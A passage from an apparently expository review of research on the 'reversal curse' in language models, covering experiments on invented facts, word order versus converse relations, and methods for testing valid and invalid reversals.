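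*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), a controlled study, similarly attributes the failures mainly to order rather than to a misunderstanding of inverse relations, because forward and reverse accuracy became nearly identical once training included both orders.

Sometimes the order that is rarer in text starts with the famous name. Another LessWrong commenter asked ChatGPT about the work for which the physicist Ed Witten won a Fields Medal, a mathematics prize, in 1990. ChatGPT replied that Witten had never won one, but when asked who won the medal in 1990, it included him. This may be because text about prizes often gives the year and then the winners.

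Word order in the data doesn't fully explain reversal errors, because masked diffusion language models also make them, even though they learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a passage using the text before and after. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, list explanations that other researchers have proposed, including asymmetry in the data or the relations, the fragmentation of names, and how far the two directions share internal representations, but they don't estimate how much each contributes. In their own editing experiments, most of the improvement on reverse questions came only when they also explicitly wrote the reverse direction into the model.

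Frequency and a failure to infer can both contribute to the celebrity gap. If a model carried facts over from one order to the other, it wouldn't matter that few sentences put the parent first, because the sentences that put the child first would be enough. Without that transfer, the model has to rely on the few parent-first sentences, so it more often fails to name the child when given the parent. A shared name is different, because even a predictor that reversed every fact would have to split its probability among all the people who fit.

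The table shows how a tester could tell these possibilities apart.

| Finding | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The correct answer is more probable than a random name, and a detail that identifies the person in the question raises it further | Several people share the name |
| The gap disappears when the tester compares facts that have equally many sentences in the order each question needs | Direction frequency explains which question is harder |
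| Reverse accuracy rises with the number of reverse sentences but not with the number of forward ones | The model learns the two orders separately |
| The correct answer becomes more probable as forward sentences increase, even when no reverse sentences exist | The model carries some knowledge over to the other order |

### Measuring direction frequency

A tester can most reliably measure how often each direction of a fact appears when the model's training text is public, as OLMo's is. For other models, counts from open text such as Dolma, which OLMo was trained on, are only an estimate. A study by He and colleagues found similar gaps in Llama and Qwen models, whose training text they couldn't inspect, so Dolma's counts may be a reasonable guide to which names are common in other models' training text.

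1. Link the entities. Entity linking means working out which person or thing each mention refers to. Searching for a name alone merges everyone who shares it and misses people who appear under another name, as Tom Cruise's mother does. He and colleagues searched for every known name of each entity and added up the results, which deals with the second problem but not the first. Berglund and colleagues suggest using an existing set of entity links for the training text of two open models, GPT-J and Bloom.

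2. Count both orders. Include only passages that state the relation, since a film review may mention a star and the star's mother without saying how they are related. Count "Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer" as child first and "Mary Lee Pfeiffer, the mother of Tom Cruise" as parent first. Look beyond single sentences too. If a text says "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*. She also wrote the sequel", the word "she" refers to Barrington after the film's title. One LessWrong commenter suggested that such text might teach a model the reverse order, and the authors replied that a text which repeats A after B already contains both orders. Large collections need an efficient search method. He and colleagues built a compressed index of Dolma that found 100 entities in 20 minutes, compared with 20 hours for an ordinary text search.

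3. Match facts on frequency. Compare forward questions about facts that appear ten times in forward order with reverse questions about facts that appear ten times in reverse order. The answers should also be about equally well known, because models produce common names more readily. The commenter who brought up Einstein and Ulm recommended a similar precaution for tests on people, using pairs in which both items are equally prominent.

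4. Look for transfer. Take facts with no reverse sentences at all, and check whether the correct answer becomes more probable as the number of forward sentences increases. Compare it with random names that appear about as often in the text. Otherwise, a name could become more probable just because the model has had more training on it, as happened with Zorald Pfaff.

5. Check whether someone has since published the example in reverse. Berglund and colleagues' paper contains the sentence "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise", and many people have discussed it online. A model trained on web text from after September 2023 may have learned the answer in that order, so its success wouldn't show that it can reverse a fact. Invented facts have the same problem once they are public, and the paper prints the link between Uriah Hawthorne and *Abyssal Melodies* in both orders. A tester should search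 for both orders in text from before the end of the model's training, and replace any example that already appears in reverse.

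## Testing reversals that are certainly valid

Reversals are hard to test with facts about real people, because people have siblings and share names, and outsiders can't inspect the training text. An experimenter can avoid all of these problems by inventing the people and writing every sentence about them. Berglund and colleagues did this in their main experiment, and the models still failed to reverse the facts. Because a reverse question often changes the relation as well as the order of the names, other researchers have since tried to find out which part of the task causes the failure.

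### Invented people with one description each

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 write pairs of names and descriptions, such as "Daphne Barrington" and "the director of *A Journey Through Time*". They meant each description to fit only one person, so that the training sentence would state an identity and the reverse question would have one answer. They randomly divided the pairs into three groups of 30. The first group appeared only with the name first, the second only with the description first, and the third in both orders, in separate sentences. The third group was meant to show the model that facts of this kind reverse.

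Each fact had 30 wordings for each order it appeared in, making 3,600 short training sentences in total. The researchers fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-3 on these sentences, three times each. They then asked about each fact in the two single-order groups, using ten wordings that weren't in the training text. The table gives the results for the largest model, GPT-3-175B.

| Order in training | Forward question | Reverse question |
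|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% (asks for the description) | 0.0% (asks for the name) |
| Description first | 96.7% (asks for the name) | 0.1% (asks for the description) |

For name-first facts, the reverse question asks for a name, so exact match is a fair way to score it. The model got 96.7% of names right when the training text put the description first, so it had no general trouble producing names. But none of its 900 reverse answers about name-first facts gave the correct name.

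The researchers found no reversal when they varied the training settings, repeated the test on a Llama-1 model, or ran a larger version on the smallest GPT-3 model. The larger version used 100 facts per group and 100 wordings of each fact, and reverse accuracy was 0.0% for both groups.

They also found the effect with instructions, where there is no relation to convert. Some Llama-1 models learned instructions like "Answer *question* with *answer*", and others learned "Answer with *answer* when you see *question*". Both forms require the same behaviour. The training text included 1,000 worked examples of following the instructions, and the test used 100 other instructions that had no examples. Accuracy was above 80% when the instruction put the question first and below 7% when it put the answer first.

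GPT-3 reversed the facts about invented people almost perfectly when those facts were in the prompt. This control shows that the sentences were clear enough to reverse and that GPT-3 could write the names. It doesn't show much more, because a model can copy a name from its prompt.

### What 30 facts can detect

A score of zero on 30 facts doesn't prove that a model can't reverse any facts. A model that could reverse one fact in 20 would still have a 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, chance of scoring zero. In the larger version with 100 facts, that chance is under 1%, though that version was run only once.

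Exact match may also have been too strict because it could miss a weakly learned link between a description and its name. In training, names came after descriptions only in the description-first and both-order groups. When asked about a description from the name-first group, the model might therefore have given a name from one of those other groups instead of the correct one.

The likelihood test can detect such a link. For each name-first fact, Berglund and colleagues gave the model the description in ten wordings and averaged the log-probability (the natural logarithm of the probability) it assigned to the correct name. They did the same for a random name. They ran this comparison on all 12 fine-tuned models, and the table shows one run for each model size. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the model treated correct and random names alike. Researchers usually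 require a p-value below 0.05 to call a difference statistically significant.

| Model size (parameters) | Correct name | Random name | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | −10.69 | −10.54 | 0.77 |
| 1.3 billion | −10.31 | −9.32 | 0.11 |
| 6.7 billion | −10.20 | −9.26 | 0.07 |
| 175 billion | −10.87 | −11.15 | 0.62 |

A log-probability of −10.69 is about one chance in 44,000. None of the 12 differences was significant in either statistical test. The 175-billion-parameter run in the table is the only one in which the correct names scored higher.

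We can also estimate from the published differences and p-values how large an effect had to be for the test to detect it. The standard error of the difference was usually about 0.6, so a run could reach significance only if the correct name was roughly three times as probable as a random one. The test would usually have missed a doubling. By comparison, training in the needed order made correct names thousands of times more probable. The experiment therefore rules out any useful transfer to the reverse direction, but not a very small amount.

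The choice of random names could also have hidden a trace. The paper describes them only as names from the fine-tuning set. If some came from the description-first group, those names had an advantage, because fine-tuning had trained the model to give them as answers.

### Whether the model knew enough to reverse

The critics' best reply was that people reverse the sentence about Uriah Hawthorne because they know what composers are, while a model might not know this. Berglund and colleagues answered that mentioning B should make A more probable even when a relation doesn't strictly reverse.

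This answer works only if the expected increase is large enough for the test to detect, and it is. Suppose a reader knows nothing about composers but has seen *Abyssal Melodies* mentioned with Hawthorne 30 times and with nobody else. Suppose also that, when asked for a name to go with the title, the reader gives Hawthorne a probability of only 10% and divides the rest equally among the other 89 invented people. Hawthorne is then about ten times as probable as any other name, well above the threefold difference the test needed.

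Thirty both-order facts may have been too few to teach the model that such sentences reverse, but Coda-Forno and colleagues gave models far more evidence. Their simplest dataset has 1,000 abstract symbols and 20 relations, each with a converse, so that "A > B" has the reverse "B < A". Because the symbols are abstract, knowledge of composers could not have helped. The training text included 19,800 of the 20,000 facts in both directions, or about 990 for each relation, which is ample evidence that every relation reverses. An ordinary next-token model trained from scratch on this text still scored close to 0% on the reverses of the other 200 facts.

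### Separating the converse from word order

Moving from "A is the father of B" to "B is the son of A" changes both the relation and the order of the names. A model that fails this test might not have learned that fathers have sons, or it might be unable to produce a name that came first in the training sentence. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, from January 2026, distinguishes these explanations by using four kinds of question about the same sentence.

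| Question after "A is the father of B" | Answer | Needs the converse? | Order of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is the father of who? | B | No | As in training |
| Who is the father of B? | A | No | Reversed |
| Who is the son of A? | B | Yes | As in training |
| B is the son of who? | A | Yes | Reversed |

The researchers trained small models from scratch on text about invented trios of people. In each trio, one pair had a relation with an inverse (father and son, husband and wife, or uncle and niece), and another pair had a symmetric relation (friend, brother or spouse). Everyone also had a job. For most trios, the text gave the facts about people in both directions, so that a model could learn the rules. For 500 others, it gave only one direction, and the researchers tested the models on these. Before testing, they trained the models to answer questions, using only the trios with complete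 facts.

With 2,000 complete trios and ten paragraphs about each, accuracy on questions like "Who is the son of A?" rose above 95%. Accuracy dropped sharply when the question reversed the order of the names, whether or not it needed the converse. The wording of the questions can't explain this, because "Who is the …" reverses the order when the question uses the original relation but keeps it when the question uses the converse, and accuracy was higher in both cases when the names kept their training order.

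Symmetric and inverse relations also gave similar results. Reversing a symmetric relation needs no new word, since if A is B's friend, B is A's friend. Reversing an inverse relation requires the model to connect two words, such as "father" and "son". If models failed because they hadn't learned that connection, they should have done worse on inverse relations.

A model could answer "Who is the son of A?" without using the converse. In the test trios, only one statement relates A to another person, and it names B after A, so a model that just recalls who comes after A will be right. The model could also ignore the relation word, which would make symmetric and inverse relations equally easy.

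The study's test on new people suggests that this happened with the smaller training sets. The researchers gave the model a sentence such as "A is the father of B", followed by "B is the son of", and the model had to supply A. Models that had seen 2,000 complete trios scored close to 0%, although they got over 95% on "Who is the son of A?". With 10,000 trios, accuracy on new people reached 95% for inverse relations and 97% for symmetric ones, so those models had probably learned the rule. The researchers accept that matching names within such a short prompt could still explain some of that success.

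The order of the names wasn't fully controlled either. Each paragraph contained several sentences about the same trio in random order, so a sentence about B's job could come before "A is the father of B". The model then had to predict A after seeing B. This may explain why accuracy on "Who is the father of B?" reached about 50% at best, rather than staying near zero, as it did in the experiment on invented celebrities. Seeing B first would have made the reversed questions easier, so the true effect of order may be larger than the one measured.

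The researchers also report that the gap disappeared for jobs, which the training text gave in both orders ("chef is the job of A" and "A works as a chef"). This doesn't show that a model could go from the job to the person, because the paper's example questions for the two directions, "What is the job of A?" and "A's job is what?", both give the person and ask for the job. Asking who has a given job would also have had several correct answers, since the data had only 300 jobs.

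The comparison with a masked diffusion model, which also has to fill in names at the start of a sentence, is more informative. The researchers trained one with the same number of layers, and its accuracy was nearly identical in the two orders, averaging about 4% higher on reversed questions. They consider their method for training diffusion models from scratch immature, especially in the question-answering stage. They therefore claim only that accuracy differs little between the two orders, and leave a full comparison of accuracy to later work.

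All the text in the study came from a few sentence templates, and most of the results come from single training runs. The inverse pairs also depend on a rule of the invented data that doesn't hold in ordinary English. A father's child may be a daughter, but in these trios the child is always a son.

### Crossing word order with the relation word

In *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison on a pretrained model, which could already have learned what "father" and "child" mean. They used 1,513 pairs of celebrities and their parents and wrote each fact in four ways, naming either the child or the parent first and using either "child" or a parent word ("father" or "mother"). They fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA-7B on each version and asked every copy the same eight questions.

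In the table, A is the celebrity and B is the parent. Each figure is the average for two wordings of the question. The relation word is the same if the training text and the question both use "father" or "mother", or both use "child".

| Training sentence | Same order, same word | Same order, other word | Reversed order, same word | Reversed order, other word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's father is B | 99.7% | 93.2% | 6.1% | 6.5% |
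| A is B's child | 98.7% | 71.2% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| B is A's father | 96.4% | 98.5% | 4.7% | 2.1% |
| B's child is A | 99.1% | 98.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

Word order almost completely determines the result. After training on "B's child is A", the model answered "B is whose father?" correctly 99% of the time, although this question requires the converse relation. After training on "B is A's father", it answered "Who is A's father?" correctly only 6% of the time, although only the order had changed. If the model had failed because it didn't understand the converse, it would have done badly on the first question and well on the second.

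The one low figure for questions in the training order, 71.2%, arises because "A is B's child" doesn't specify whether B is A's mother or father, so a model asked for the father has to infer from the parents' names which one he is. The few correct answers in the reversed order may come from pretraining, since these are real people who were probably mentioned in LLaMA's pretraining data.

Guo and colleagues then tried to help the models reason by adding worked examples to the prompt. For a model that had learned "A's father is B", each example stated another fact in the training order and then reversed it, as in "C's father is D. D is C's child." This barely helped, because to follow the examples, the model has to start with the child's name, which it can't retrieve.

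Changing the training text worked much better. The researchers used another language model to divide each sentence into names and phrases, then trained on the pieces in their original, reversed or random order, with equal probability. After this training, the model that had seen "A's father is B" answered about 95% of the reversed questions correctly. When the researchers instead reversed individual tokens, which breaks up names, that model answered at most 13% correctly. The 95% result supports the claim that training in both orders closes the gap, and is much better evidence for it than the job questions.

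### One stored fact or two

A model that reverses a fact correctly might store the fact once and be able to recall it given either A or B, or it might have learned "A is B" and "B is A" separately. In the second case, training has added the reversed fact without teaching the model to infer it.

Coda-Forno and colleagues studied this with two kinds of training that hide parts of a sentence. In masked language modelling, a model fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. The other method adapts a left-to-right model by showing it a copy of the sentence with gaps and having it write out the full sentence. Both sometimes require the model to predict the first-named item from the second. The researchers also ran a version that never hid the first-named item.

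| Test | Masked language model | Left-to-right model with a gapped copy | First-named item never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols ("A > B") | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons ("femp are more dangerous than glon") | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Seeing text on both sides was therefore not enough, because the models also had to practise producing the first-named item. In another test, the researchers never hid the second item, B, so the model saw it while predicting the rest of the sentence but never had to predict it. The model then couldn't complete "A >" with B, even though the question was in the forward direction and the model had seen the sentence many times.

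These tests differ in how certain the reversal is. "B < A" is the exact converse of "A > B", and the celebrity sentences state identities. "Glon are less dangerous than …" is also a true converse. But many things can be more dangerous than glon, so the reverse question has one answer only if the training text compares glon with a single thing. The researchers' fourth dataset, a hierarchy of invented categories, has the same problem because a category like "mammals" has many members.

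To look for a shared record, the researchers compared the models' internal activity when answering in each direction. The activity for a fact and its reverse remained far apart. In the left-to-right model, a simple classifier trained to recognise the difference between a fact and its reverse couldn't distinguish it from the difference between two unrelated facts. The researchers conclude that the models probably store the two directions separately.

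That conclusion is plausible but far from settled. The researchers measured activity just before the model answers, and the answer is B in one direction and A in the other. That difference alone could make the activity differ, even if both answers came from one record. The researchers also looked only for linear patterns, and they note that a nonlinear connection could exist.

Kim and colleagues found evidence of such a connection in different models. They trained models from scratch on 1,000 invented families of ten. For half the families, the text never said who anyone's father or mother was, though it named the parents' sons and daughters. All 27 models learned the training text perfectly. Those trained with little weight decay, a setting that discourages large weights, failed to work out the missing parents. With stronger weight decay, some runs still failed while others were almost perfect.

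In a successful model, they could describe each relation r with a matrix M. If s and o are the lists of numbers that represent the subject and the object, the model's score for the fact is close to:

sᵀ M o

The converse uses the same matrix with its rows and columns exchanged, because oᵀ Mᵀ s equals sᵀ M o. Family members in this experiment shared a family name, which narrowed the possible answers to a few people and made the task easier than retrieving an unrelated name. The result still shows that an autoregressive model can sometimes infer a fact in an order that its training text never used.

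Masked diffusion models may share information between directions too. Jeon and colleagues point out that filling the gaps in "___ is B" and "B is ___" are different tasks, because B is on opposite sides of the gap. In their one-layer model, B adds α × Y to the score for A, where Y is how strongly B suggests A regardless of their positions, and α is how much attention the model pays to B in its position. Training on the first task increases Y, which can also raise the score for A in the second. Their proof covers only the one-layer model, though they found evidence consistent with this in larger ones.

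In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2026), Wang and Sun conjecture that a model fails to reverse facts because its representations of a concept are inconsistent and become entangled with those of other concepts. If a model represents Alice differently at the start and end of a sentence, it may have no single representation of her to attach the fact to.

### Reversal without any reversed facts

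Experiments by Coda-Forno and colleagues might suggest that a left-to-right model can reverse a fact only after practising that reversal. Ma and colleagues found a partial exception using an "identity bridge", a training sentence that links a person to themselves, such as "The name of Bob is Bob". This sentence adds no information about who is married to whom, but it changes which weights the model learns.

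They prove that this can work in a one-layer model, and a simplified case with one couple shows why. Imagine a 2 × 2 matrix whose columns are the name in the question and whose rows are the name in the answer, with Alice before Bob in each. A large entry means a strong link. Under the paper's assumptions, training tends towards the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size that favours repeated patterns. For a 2 × 2 matrix M, it is:

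√(sum of the squared entries + 2 × |det M|)

Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" requires a 1 in Alice's column and Bob's row. Let x be the link from Bob back to Alice. The matrix rows are (0, x) and (1, 0), and the norm is 1 + x for x ≥ 0. The norm is smallest when x = 0, so the model learns no reverse link.

Identity sentences add a link from each person to themselves, which changes the rows to (1, x) and (1, 1). The norm is √5 (about 2.24) when x = 0 and exactly 2 when x = 1. The matrix with the smaller norm now includes the link from Bob to Alice, even though no sentence stated it. However, the proof assumes that the model represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", so it takes the converse for granted and concerns only whether the model can retrieve the name.

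Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned a small pretrained model, Llama-3.2-1B, on 100 couples with randomly matched names, and separately on 100 parent-child pairs. In both tasks, reverse accuracy was about 0% with ordinary training and about 50% with the identity bridge. Sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't work. The model needed sentences such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". That sentence also establishes that Alice is a wife, which "Alice's husband is Bob" doesn't establish. For parents and children, the equivalent sentence has a single answer only because each parent in the data has one child.

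These sentences train the model to produce "Alice", but never after "Bob". The result is therefore compatible with the finding that a model must learn to predict the first-named item, but it shows that the model doesn't always need training in predicting that item from the second.

The method is fragile. Models often learned to copy the name in the question instead, giving "Bob" as the name of Bob's wife. Accuracy also depended on weight decay, with 12% at one setting and 55% at another, and on the length of the names. It was nearly 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers, but about 10% for three-token names such as "Catalina".

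## Checking whether a model rejects invalid reversals

A model that reversed every fact it learned would score 100% on a test containing only valid reversals. In one task from *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, models learn invented pairs such as "a12 a64 has a feature b54 b42", are trained on the reversed form of half of them, and must produce the reversed form of the rest. Every pair in the task is reversible, so the task doesn't test whether a model rejects invalid reversals.

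Researchers can make this mistake too. In a list of ideas for future work, Berglund and colleagues suggest testing logical implications, and their example pairs "X implies Y" with "Not X implies not Y". That inference is invalid. Being a dog implies being an animal, but a cat is not a dog and is still an animal. A model that passed a test built on the printed example would have learned a fallacy. The valid form is "not Y implies not X".

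### A test with two sides

A fair test pairs valid reversals with invalid ones built from the same facts. A reversal is invalid if it doesn't follow from the original statement, whether it is false or merely unsettled. The tester counts how many valid reversals the model accepts (hits) and how many invalid ones it accepts (false acceptances).

| Original fact | Valid reversal | Invalid reversal |
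|---|---|---|
| Ana is the mother of Ben | Ben has Ana as a mother | Ben is the mother of Ana |
| All dogs are animals | Some animals are dogs | All animals are dogs |
| Ben has Ana as a mother | Ana is the mother of Ben | Ana is the mother of Ben and of nobody else |

The test should use invented people and classes, so that a model can't judge a reversal such as "all blickets are wugs" from facts in its training data. A model can reject "all animals are dogs" using facts about cats, without working out whether it follows from "all dogs are animals".

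Suppose a tester gives three models 100 valid and 100 invalid reversals.

| Model | Hits (the score on a valid-only test) | False acceptances | Accuracy on all 200 | Hits minus false acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reverses | 100 | 100 | 50% | 0 |
| Never reverses | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Discriminates | 85 | 10 | 87.5% | 75 |

The model that distinguishes valid from invalid reversals scores below the model that always reverses if the test has only valid items, and below the model that never reverses if it has only invalid items. Subtracting the false acceptance rate from the hit rate gives a score near zero for any model whose answers don't depend on validity, including one that says "yes" to a random 60% of the items. With 100 items of each kind, the margin of error on the 75-point difference is about 9 points either way, and with ten of each it is about 29.

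An ordinary left-to-right model that has learned a fact in one order behaves like a model that never reverses facts, so its low rate of false acceptances isn't evidence that it can recognize invalid reversals. The rate becomes informative only once a model also accepts a reasonable number of valid reversals.

Yes/no questions are a weak way to run this test on facts stored in the weights, since a model can often answer them by recalling the fact in its original order. Two prompts that differ by one word work better. If a model has been trained on "Mara is older than Tobin", a tester can compare the probability it assigns to "Mara" after "Tobin is younger than" and after "Tobin is older than". Both prompts put the names in the reversed order, so word order can't explain a difference in probability. A model that had learned only that the two names appear together would assign "Mara" the same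 probability in both cases. The training facts should use "older" and "younger" equally often, so that neither word by itself makes the names more likely.

Whether a model has made a mistake depends on the relation. If Ben admires Carla, Carla is probably more likely than a stranger to admire Ben, so a model that makes "Ben" somewhat more probable after "Carla admires" hasn't made a mistake. This reasoning doesn't apply to "older than", because if Mara is older than Tobin, Tobin can't be older than Mara.

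### Early tests of symmetric and converse relations

Mruthyunjaya, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Language Models as Symbolic Knowledge Graphs*, came close to a two-sided test. They turned facts from Wikidata into sentences with a gap, such as "Lisa Simpson is a sibling of ___". Let r₁ be 1 if the model fills the gap correctly for the fact as recorded and 0 if it doesn't, and let r₂ be the same for the fact with its terms exchanged. For symmetric relations, and for pairs of inverse relations, the score is:

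(r₁ ∧ r₂) / (r₁ ∨ r₂)

For asymmetric relations, where the exchanged fact is false, the score is:

r₁ ∧ ¬r₂

A model that had learned every fact and always reversed them would get full marks for symmetric relations and zero for asymmetric ones. The table gives the scores for each model's first answer.

| Model | Symmetric | Asymmetric | Inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 11.86% | 7.00% | 18.06% |
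| RoBERTa | 8.51% | 7.50% | 12.50% |
| T5 | 8.33% | 2.30% | 0.00% |
| GPT-3 | 7.33% | 13.10% | 14.66% |
| GPT-4 | 38.19% | 21.80% | 15.34% |

The low asymmetric scores mostly reflect facts the models didn't know, rather than invalid reversals they accepted. The paper's example of an asymmetric relation is "date of birth", and to accept the invalid reversal a model would have to answer that a date's date of birth is a person. For relations like this, r₂ is almost always 0, so the score measures only whether the model knows the original fact. When the researchers allowed GPT-3 five guesses, its asymmetric score rose from 13.1% to 30.8%, although the extra guesses also gave it more chances to make the invalid reversal. A model with the reversal curse would do well on this measure because it fails to reverse facts in general, even if it couldn't tell which reversals are invalid.

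The other formula gives 0/0 when a model misses a fact in both directions. Those facts presumably drop out of the average, so a model that recalls very few facts can outscore one that recalls many. This may be how BERT, a small model from 2018, beat GPT-4 on inverse relations. The relation labels are also rough. Mruthyunjaya and colleagues called a relation symmetric if at least half of its facts were symmetric. Their example of an inverse pair is "instance of" and "has part", which aren't inverses, since Fido is an instance of a dog but not a part of one.

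Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models*, applied a similar symmetry score to synonyms and antonyms, and gave people the same task. To get credit for "victory" and "defeat", a model has to produce each as the opposite of the other. A pair it misses in both directions counts as zero, so a low score may only mean that the model never learned the pair. Across the six word relations they studied, they found a significant gap between people and the six models tested. The symmetry score doesn't test whether a model rejects invalid reversals. Another of their measures comes closer, because it records how often a model mistakes one relation for another. For example, completing "a bird is a kind of" with "robin" is both such a mistake and an invalid reversal of "a robin is a kind of bird".

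Qi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation of LLMs' Inefficacy in Understanding Converse Relations*, put the reversal in the prompt. Their benchmark, ConvRe, has 1,240 facts covering 17 relations. Each prompt first defines a notation, such as "(x, has part, y)" meaning that x has a part called y. The model must then choose whether "(?, has part, hilt)" refers to something that has a hilt or something that is part of a hilt. In the other half of the test, the definition is reversed, so "(x, has part, y)" means that x is part of y, and the correct answer is something that is part of a hilt.

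A model that ignored the definition and always took the usual meaning would score 100% on the normal half and 0% on the flipped half, for an average of 50%. GPT-4 scored 98.7% and 22.7%, for an average of about 61%. Larger models tended to do worse on the flipped half, which Qi and colleagues attribute to stronger habits from training. With worked examples, a hint and step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 scored above 90% on a harder, reworded version of the flipped questions. The early GPT-4 could therefore follow a flipped definition but usually didn't. These figures are now mainly of historical interest. They also concern instructions in a prompt, so they aren't direct evidence about facts stored in the weights.

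ConvRe's rules for choosing relations are worth copying. Qi and colleagues left out symmetric relations, for which both readings are right. They also left out relations such as "native language", because a language can't have a native language, so the types of the two items would reveal the correct reading. The same rule would also exclude "date of birth".

### Illicit conversion in people and models

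Logicians call the invalid step from "all A are B" to "all B are A" illicit conversion. *Exploring Reasoning Biases in Large Language Models Through Syllogism* (2024) gives the example of someone who hears that all students who score above 90 receive an A and concludes that all students with an A scored above 90.

People make the corresponding mistake with "if". From "if P, then Q" and "Q", many conclude "P". In *Is clinical, musculoskeletal pain associated with poorer logical reasoning?*, participants accepted this invalid inference 82% of the time, but accepted the valid inference from "not Q" to "not P" only 59% of the time. The test had just two items of each kind, and in an earlier study cited for comparison the acceptance rates were 63% and 72%. Time pressure can remove almost all of the difference in acceptance between valid and invalid conclusions. In *Conflict detection with invalid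 inferences*, people who had to answer quickly accepted 63% of valid conclusions and 62% of invalid ones, so hits minus false acceptances was about 1 point.

People don't reverse every statement, though. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2023) describes an order effect in syllogisms, arguments in which two premises connect three classes. When one premise names A before B and the other names B before C, people tend to draw conclusions that name A before C, even though the order in which the premises name the classes doesn't affect which conclusions follow.

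Syllogisms can reveal illicit conversion in a model, but only if the tester picks the right ones. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners* (2024) worked out how a reasoner who converts statements freely would answer. That reasoner gets 33% of the valid syllogisms right but 86% of the invalid ones, because for most invalid syllogisms no conclusion follows even after illicit conversion. A model could therefore convert statements illicitly and still score well on an ordinary set of invalid syllogisms.

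*Evaluating Large Language Models with NeuBAROCO* (2023) deals with this by marking 70 problems in which the swap changes the answer. One type has the form "all dogs are animals, all dogs are mammals, therefore all animals are mammals". The conclusion doesn't follow, but it would if the first premise also meant that all animals are dogs. A tester can compare a model's accuracy on these problems with its accuracy on other arguments whose conclusions don't follow. If it does clearly worse on the marked ones, conversion is a likely reason. Errors on invalid syllogisms in general are weaker evidence of conversion. For example, *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners* gives a case where Meta's LLaMA-3 8B drew three wrong conclusions from premises that support no conclusion, and those errors need not have involved conversion.

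*Do Diagrams Help Large Language Models Reason?* (2026) uses 285 syllogisms, some of them marked as conversion cases, and sorts the answers into three groups: the conclusion follows from the premises, contradicts them, or does neither. A reversal test would benefit from the same three options, since a yes/no format can't show whether a model treats a reversal as false when the premises leave it open.

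### An answer key that runs the wrong way

In *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, Efeoglu and Paschke (2026) tested whether models can tell a relation from its converse in ordinary sentences. Their benchmark has 5,457 sentences and 27 relation labels, drawn from two existing collections, FewRel and TekGen. Each question names two items from a sentence and asks for the relation from one to the other. The options are the right label, its converse and an unrelated label. They asked every question in both directions, so a model that always chose the same label of a converse pair would be right in one direction and wrong in the other.

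They tested five open models and scored them by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label. A label's F1 combines how often the model was right when it used the label with the share of the label's true cases that it found. The table shows the results for FewRel with the original names, both with and without label definitions in the prompt.

| Model | Head to tail, no definitions | Tail to head, no definitions | Head to tail, definitions | Tail to head, definitions |
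|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.71% | 67.28% | 47.30% | 50.49% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.27% | 2.03% | 14.35% | 11.82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92% | 2.72% | 24.91% | 69.56% |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.66% | 52.87% | 32.00% | 67.50% |
| Flan-T5 XL | 36.61% | 47.65% | 40.24% | 48.54% |

The sample question in the paper is a reason to distrust these scores, because its answer key contradicts the definitions in the prompt. The question uses a sentence that mentions the physicist Niels Bohr and his son Aage, and asks for the relation from Aage to Niels Bohr. The key gives "child", which the prompt defines as "subject has object as biological, foster, and/or adoptive child". Aage is the subject, so this answer would mean that Aage has Niels Bohr as a child. Under the prompt's definitions, the right answer is "father", the male parent of the subject, but the key marks it wrong. For the question from Niels Bohr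 to Aage, the key gives "father" where the definitions require "child".

A label such as "child" can mean "A is the child of B" or "A has B as a child". The question without definitions allows either reading. The question with definitions allows only the second, but the sample key uses the first. Suppose a model follows the definitions on 95 of 100 questions that include them and picks the converse on the other five. It scores 5% against the key. A model that ignores the definitions and reads "child" as "is the child of" on 95 questions scores 95%, so the key ranks the two models in the wrong order.

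Labels such as "part of" and "followed by" don't have this problem, because their wording fixes the direction, but "child" does, and it accounts for 988 of the benchmark's sentences. Efeoglu and Paschke plan to share the data once a venue accepts the paper, and until then outsiders can't count how many answers have the wrong direction. The sample casts doubt in particular on the paper's conclusion that definitions don't consistently help, because if a definition led a model to the right answer about Aage Bohr, the model's score would fall.

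Average scores can also hide differences between the two directions. On FewRel, the average score was 35.0 from head to tail and 54.1 from tail to head, a significant difference. On TekGen, the averages were close, at 56.4 and 54.6, but for a typical relation pair and model the two directions differed by 43 points. Large gaps in opposite directions had cancelled out, which would happen if models favoured one label of a pair regardless of the direction of the question. Counting a pair as correct only when the model gets both directions right would expose this bias. The TekGen averages also cover 16 relation pairs, although only 12 of them have any sentences.

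Efeoglu and Paschke also tested whether models relied on knowing the people by replacing the names, first with invented ones and then with "XXX" and "YYY". Without definitions, the average on FewRel fell from 42.5 to 39.6 with invented names and to 37.7 with masked ones. On TekGen it fell from 55.2 to 55.0 and 52.8, and neither change was significant. Familiar names therefore seem to help only a little on average. The largest single drop, from 69.56% to 14.38% for Qwen2.5-7B with invented names, probably has another cause. If the loss of familiar names alone explained it, masking should have lowered the score at least as much, but the score with masked names was 53.36%. Efeoglu and Paschke note that a new name can change a sentence's meaning, especially for relations such as "father" and "mother".

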